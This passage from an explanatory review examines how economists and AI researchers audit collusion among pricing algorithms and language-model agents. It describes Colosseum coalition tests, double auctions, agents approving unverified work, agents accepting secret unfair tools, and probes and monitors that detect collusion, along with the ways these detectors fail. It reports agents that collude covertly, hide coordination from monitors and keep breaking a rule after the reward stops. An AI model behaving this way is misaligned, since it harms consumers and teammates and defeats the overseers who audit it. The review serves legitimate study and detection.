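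Models trained with tit-for-tat earned the same profits as models trained with a cheater, but only those trained with a cheater punished price cuts. The models trained with tit-for-tat had learned to avoid price cuts to escape a punishment that their copies would never carry out. These two pairs closely match the two pairs in the toy game.

Even the punishing models enforced their high prices weakly. The table shows the first training run, and only four of nine such runs passed the test. Their copies could still gain from price cuts of up to 5%. Tran and Yu forced only price cuts that lasted one period here, so a longer plan might have been profitable.

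Of the nine prompted language models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished. It did so under the instructions that Fish and colleagues wrote. This supports their concern about newer models, but only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so their written plans are a poor guide to their behavior.

Some high prices were errors. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the Nash profit. Other models seemed to be anchoring on the numbers they were given. Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which should make no difference because it is equivalent to changing the currency, but these models' prices moved relative to the competitive level.

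### Judging the mechanism, the price or the regret

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, defend judging collusion by outcomes because high prices are what harm consumers. They add that measuring outcomes is the only feasible test at present, because nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches a decision. But the forced price-cut test is also feasible, since it uses only the prices a seller charges and doesn't require an explanation of the model's reasoning.

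Their experiments provide indirect evidence about the mechanism. Two patient sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price, but a patient seller and a short-sighted one charged only 10% more. Deterrence would explain this, since a seller in the toy game with a discount factor below 4/7 would undercut even if punishment were certain. But patience was part of the instructions, and a model might simply associate long-term thinking with higher prices. Fish and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits lowered the average price only from 1.689 to 1.685.

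A third approach examines the seller's regret, the profit it lost by not making the best available choice. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes testing a seller's records for calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more over the same periods. A seller should fail the test with high probability if its regret appears to be at least twice the test's target level.

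A weaker standard would compare the seller's total profit only with what the best single price would have earned. A shop might pass because no single price would have earned more over the whole week, even though changing only the weekend price would have. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a rival can manipulate algorithms that meet only the weaker standard into charging high prices. It also shows that a program can exploit a loophole in the stricter standard by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are.

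In the toy game, regret is the same for both high-priced pairs. The auditor holds the rival's recorded prices fixed, so undercutting appears to earn 12 instead of 8 in every period, whether or not the rival would have punished it.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Pair that punishes cuts | Pair that never reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | The competitive price | Fails | Fails |
| Regret | The seller's records and true costs | Fails | Fails |
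| Forced price cut | Working copies of the programs and a realistic market | Fails | Passes |

The first two tests suit a regulator who wants to know whether buyers are paying too much. The forced cut helps to predict how long the high price will last and what would lower it. If one firm in the pair that never reacts installs a better program, that program will undercut the other seller and earn 12. In the pair that punishes permanently, a better program with a discount factor above 4/7 would keep its price high. Hiding each seller's prices from the other could remove the threat of punishment, but it would not affect sellers that already ignore each other.

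Regulators may be able to run this test on real programs. Calvano and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. The result would depend on how closely the simulation matched the real market, and the auditor would need to test undercutting over several periods as well as single price cuts.

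## How can an audit detect collusion in a team of agents?

Economists can compare sellers' prices with a competitive price, but a team with a shared goal usually has no such price, so an auditor needs another standard. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares the result each team of language models achieved with the best result it could have achieved. It also checks whether some members made better choices for themselves than the rest did.

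### A team with a known best result

Colosseum's tasks are distributed constraint optimisation problems. Each agent controls some of the choices, and a known formula gives the team's score for every combination of choices. In one task, agents act for software engineers who each claim a job or skip. The team gains points for finished jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when a job suits an engineer badly or two agents claim the same job. Agents know their own skills and free hours but not their colleagues', so they talk before choosing. In another task, hospital departments schedule patients while a supplier moves scarce equipment around.

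A subgroup, or coalition, colludes when it steers the team away from the shared goal. Nakamura and colleagues describe such a coalition as maximising

F(x) = (1 − λ) × team's score + λ × coalition's own goal,

where x is the list of everyone's choices and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the coalition's goal. They use three measures:

- Overall regret is the best possible team score minus the score the team earned.
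- Coalition regret is an average over the coalition's members. Each member's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice.
- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the coalition's regret.

Suppose two coalition members have regrets of 0.1 and 0.2, and two other agents have regrets of 0.3 and 0.5. The coalition's average regret is 0.15 and the others' is 0.40, so the coalition advantage is the difference, 0.25. On average, the coalition's members came closer than the others to the best choice available to them.

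Two agents can have a positive advantage without acting jointly, if each picks a sensible job on its own while their colleagues choose carelessly. An agent's role matters too. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to secretly pursue their own reward without harming the team. Coalition regret was 0.02 to 0.08 when the coalition included the supplier, and 0.2 to 0.32 when it contained only departments. Overall regret in these games stayed near its usual level, so an auditor who looked only at the team's score would have missed these coalitions.

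The coalition advantage can also be zero when a coalition takes the most valuable jobs. Suppose four equally skilled agents divide four jobs worth 10, 8, 4 and 2 points to whoever does them, and claiming a job that someone else has taken earns nothing. Two agents privately agree to take the first two jobs. They earn 18 points and the others earn 6, but nobody could earn more by changing only their own choice. Every agent's regret is therefore zero, and so is the coalition advantage. Overall regret is also zero because the team finished all four jobs. Colosseum's definition does not count this as collusion, even though two agents privately agreed to take the best jobs.

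### A private channel for two agents

The main test is whether agents collude when they merely have the opportunity. In the control games, all the agents talk in one public channel. In the "unprompted" games, two randomly chosen agents also have a private channel. Their instructions don't mention collusion, and the researchers present the private channel in the same neutral way as the public one. In the "prompted" games, the researchers tell the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

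Nakamura and colleagues ran the test on 19 models. They calculated the coalition advantage and had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many models' results differed from their control games.

| Change from the control games | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

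The paper calls collusion direct when it appears in both the messages and the actions. In hidden collusion, the pair gains an advantage but the judge finds little sign of collusion in its messages. In attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", agents plan to collude but often make ordinary choices. Eleven models gained an advantage but only two had a clearly higher score from the judge, so the main text concludes that a private channel with ordinary instructions mostly produces hidden collusion.

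### Eleven models out of 19

That conclusion depends on counting any increase in advantage, however small, but counting a rise in the judge's score only if it is at least a whole point. If the private channel had no effect, each model's advantage would still be about as likely to rise as to fall. If we treat the 19 models as coin tosses, 11 or more would show a rise 32% of the time, and 15 or more only about 1% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the result with instructions to favour the pair.

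An appendix to the paper reports a better test, which uses the size of each change and compares games with the same random seed. Across the 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It also raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 in the task's own reward units, but that estimate is uncertain (interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.25). The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion as mainly attempted, in talk, which nearly reverses the main text's conclusion. The appendix is more convincing than the main text, although its interval for advantage is wide enough to include a real gain.

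Nakamura and colleagues also increased the number of seeds for GPT-4.1-mini from 10 to 50. The private channel raised this model's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they had picked the model because its advantage was high in the first test, and they call the result exploratory. If the 50 seeds include the original 10, any lucky results that led them to pick the model could also inflate the new estimate. Analysing only the 40 new seeds would avoid this.

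Talk and action were not clearly correlated across models either. With ordinary instructions, the correlation between the change in advantage and the change in the judge's score was −0.24 (interval −0.63 to 0.24). Campbell and Fiske argued that two measures of the same quality should agree, so either these measure different things or 19 models are too few to show the connection.

### Secrecy or simply more talk

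The rise in the judge's score is real, but it may not mean that the agents were colluding. The average rise was small, at half a point on a scale of 0 to 5. The simplest of the judge's three rubrics defines a score of 2 as mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation", and it lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion. Giving two agents a private channel might therefore raise the score whatever they used it for.

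The judge applies its rubrics roughly as people do. Three people rated 36 conversations without knowing which condition each came from. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the median human rating was 0.67 on the simplest rubric and about 0.4 on the other two. This agreement doesn't show whether the rubrics separate collusion from honest private planning, since the people used the same rubrics.

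A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk. They might use it to compare skills and avoid claiming the same job, which would lower their regret without any intention of harming the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't fully separate secrecy from the extra capacity to communicate. Three controls would help:

- **An equal public channel.** The same two agents get the same number of extra messages, but everyone can read them. If their advantage rises just as much, secrecy is not the cause. *CollabSim* (2026), a set of experiments on collaboration between language models, already varies how much agents can say separately from what information they can see.
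- **A shuffled partner.** Each agent receives private messages from an agent in a different game. If the pair keeps its advantage, the advantage doesn't come from coordinating with each other.
- **Randomly chosen pairs.** The researchers already chose the linked pair at random, so they didn't favour agents with good jobs. They could also calculate the advantage of every other pair in the same game. Six agents form 15 pairs. If the channel has no effect, the linked pair is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 15th, for an average rank of 8. Over ten games, an average rank of 5 or better would occur by luck less than 2% of the time.

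Another of the paper's experiments comes close to the first control. GPT-5.4-mini agents told to favour their pair played on 40 seeds, with and without a monitor that read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team. The monitor reduced the pair's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The pair could still exchange as many private messages as before, so this is good evidence that secrecy mattered when agents were told to collude, although the reports may also have helped the other agents by revealing which jobs the pair wanted. Running the same experiment with ordinary instructions would show whether secrecy also matters when agents aren't told to collude.

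The monitor would be less suitable for detecting collusion in everyday use. It is instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which job, even one that affects no one else. It would therefore flag two agents who privately divided up the work only to avoid duplicating it.

Colosseum also requires the auditor to know which agents might be colluding. A team of six has 56 possible coalitions of two to five members, and an auditor who checked them all would probably find one with a large advantage by chance. Nakamura and colleagues list other limits. The method needs an explicit goal and a score that can be divided among the agents, and it leaves out memory and delayed consequences. Most of the teams they tested were copies of a single model. The researchers infer collusion from the agents' actions, so their measures don't establish intent.

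### What other audits count as evidence

Studies of other settings have counted very different things as collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) examined the prices and reasoning of sellers in a simulated market. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered game players a secret advantage. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of collusion inside the models.

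| Study | What counts as evidence of collusion | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Lower regret than the rest of the team, or collusive talk | Better individual choices, or more room to talk |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Reasoning about coordination, and high asking prices | The same pressure on every seller |
| Cahyono | Both agents approve work they could not verify | Each agent's own habit |
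| Zeng and Rudzicz | Accepting a secret tool described as unfair | Readiness to accept any tool |
| Rose and colleagues | Internal activity typical of colluding agents | Having read an instruction to collude |

### The same result for separate reasons

Agrawal and colleagues simulated a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an asking price. Five sellers each valued a unit of metal at $80, and five buyers each valued it at $100. The researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. They ran ten 30-round sessions in which sellers could message one another and ten in which they couldn't. A language model rated the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination.

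When sellers could send messages, their reasoning showed more coordination, and their asking prices were higher and grew closer together. Yet the average trade price was $90.52, with an interval from $88.06 to $92.87. The sellers' total profit averaged $451, compared with $613 without messages, though the intervals for the two averages overlap. There is therefore no sign that any collusion raised the sellers' profits.

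The $90 standard is also questionable. Each agent could trade only one lot per round, so at any price between $80 and $100, all five sellers would want to sell one lot and all five buyers would want to buy one. Supply equals demand throughout that range, so $90 is no more competitive than $95.

Sellers can also ask for similar high prices because they have similar instructions. In another version, each seller received a message from its chief executive threatening to decommission it if its profit margins were poor. The average trade price rose to $96.26. Agrawal and colleagues consider this evidence of collusion but acknowledge that pressure alone may make sellers more reluctant to lower their prices. The message is a shared cue, like the lamp in the left-right matching game. Sending it to only one seller would show whether the others follow that seller's prices.

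Cahyono also tried two market games but abandoned them because new agents showed no competitive behaviour to start from. In the main experiment, two agents each check a piece of code, then approve or reject the other's result. The rules allow an agent to approve only after reading the other's complete log, which never fits into the short messages they can send. Agents earn a reward when their verdict matches whether the other's work was correct, so approving usually earns the reward. Cahyono counts the pair as colluding when both approve. Pairs that never received rewards never colluded, which gives this experiment a clearer starting point than the market games.

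After the agents had begun colluding, Cahyono told them that rewards had stopped, but the three models tested still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. In another version, rewards stopped and a new agent with no memory replaced one member of each pair. The newcomers never approved unverified work, but the remaining agents kept approving it in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts. Much of what looked like a joint scheme was therefore two agents' separate habits. The partner still had some influence, since two of the models approved less often with a newcomer than with their old partner.

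These agents also probably weren't covering for each other. When Cahyono planted faulty work and let the agents send complete logs, they approved the work in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests they were working around a rule they couldn't follow, which Cahyono accepts was reasonable at first. The result is weaker evidence of collusion than of agents continuing to break a rule after the incentive is gone.

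Agents can cause harm together while each one's record looks normal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers bidding programs that two firms build on the same underlying model. Suppose each program bids $10 or $6 with equal probability. If they bid independently, the higher bid is $10 in 75% of auctions, so a seller who receives the higher bid averages $9. If both programs base their choice on the same public data and always bid alike, the higher bid is $10 only half the time and the seller averages $8. Each program's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so an audit has to examine the two records together. The harm comes from a shared cue, which neither firm needs to know about, so forcing one program to change its bid would not affect the other.

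### Willingness, instructions and decisions

An audit can also give agents a chance to collude and see whether they take it. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents a tool, either a private message channel or private strategic advice, and told them it was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, who also had to agree. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

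Those ten models also accepted fair tools, available to every player, 95% to 100% of the time, so they might have accepted the unfair tools simply because they tend to accept whatever they are offered. But the larger models among them nearly always refused when the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool.

The two models that refused the unfair tools also show why a comparison is necessary. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the fair tools every time, so it was distinguishing between fair and unfair offers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered the same private tools without calling them unfair, Qwen accepted them 58% of the time and Claude every time. Refusing an offer labelled "unfair" is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse the same advantage without the label.

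Agents can also accept a tool without using it. GPT-4.1 always accepted the private channel, but an alliance formed only 30% of the time, because the model often chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused. Agents' behavior after accepting a channel is better evidence of joint action. In a bluffing card game played by smaller models, agents with a private channel challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In 74% of their private messages, they made or confirmed agreements not to challenge each other.

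Messages don't always reveal collusion so plainly. Rose and colleagues report that in one simulated environment, agents explicitly stated their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. They instead use probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity while it writes. They combine the probe scores of all the agents, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which ones are colluding. For each of four models, the best method separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, even on a kind of task the probes had not been trained on. The probes worked less well when agents colluded without being instructed to.

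Mohsin and Rahman (2026) explain why in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They ran 2,500 simulated committee discussions and added agents that received the instruction but refused it. A probe trained the way Rose and colleagues had trained theirs had a 0.46 probability of scoring a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen refuser, where 0.5 is chance. In an early version of the benchmark, a probe also flagged every "colluder" that had no partner.

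Training a probe on refusers as well raised its score to 1.00, but mostly because it could detect a note in the refusers' instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from what the model read, the score fell to 0.61. They also found that timing can make a monitor look better than it is. Flagging anyone who voted for the colluders' option scored 0.99 for successful collusion after the committee voted, but detected nothing before the vote.

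To test whether a probe can detect the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on those choices still scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instructions. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the model instead of stating it in the instructions, and probes identified these agents with a score of 0.995. That score could partly reflect other traces of the training.

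The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote and wrongly flagged 1% of the other discussions. If 100 of 10,000 committees were colluding, it would catch 45 and wrongly flag 99 others, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.
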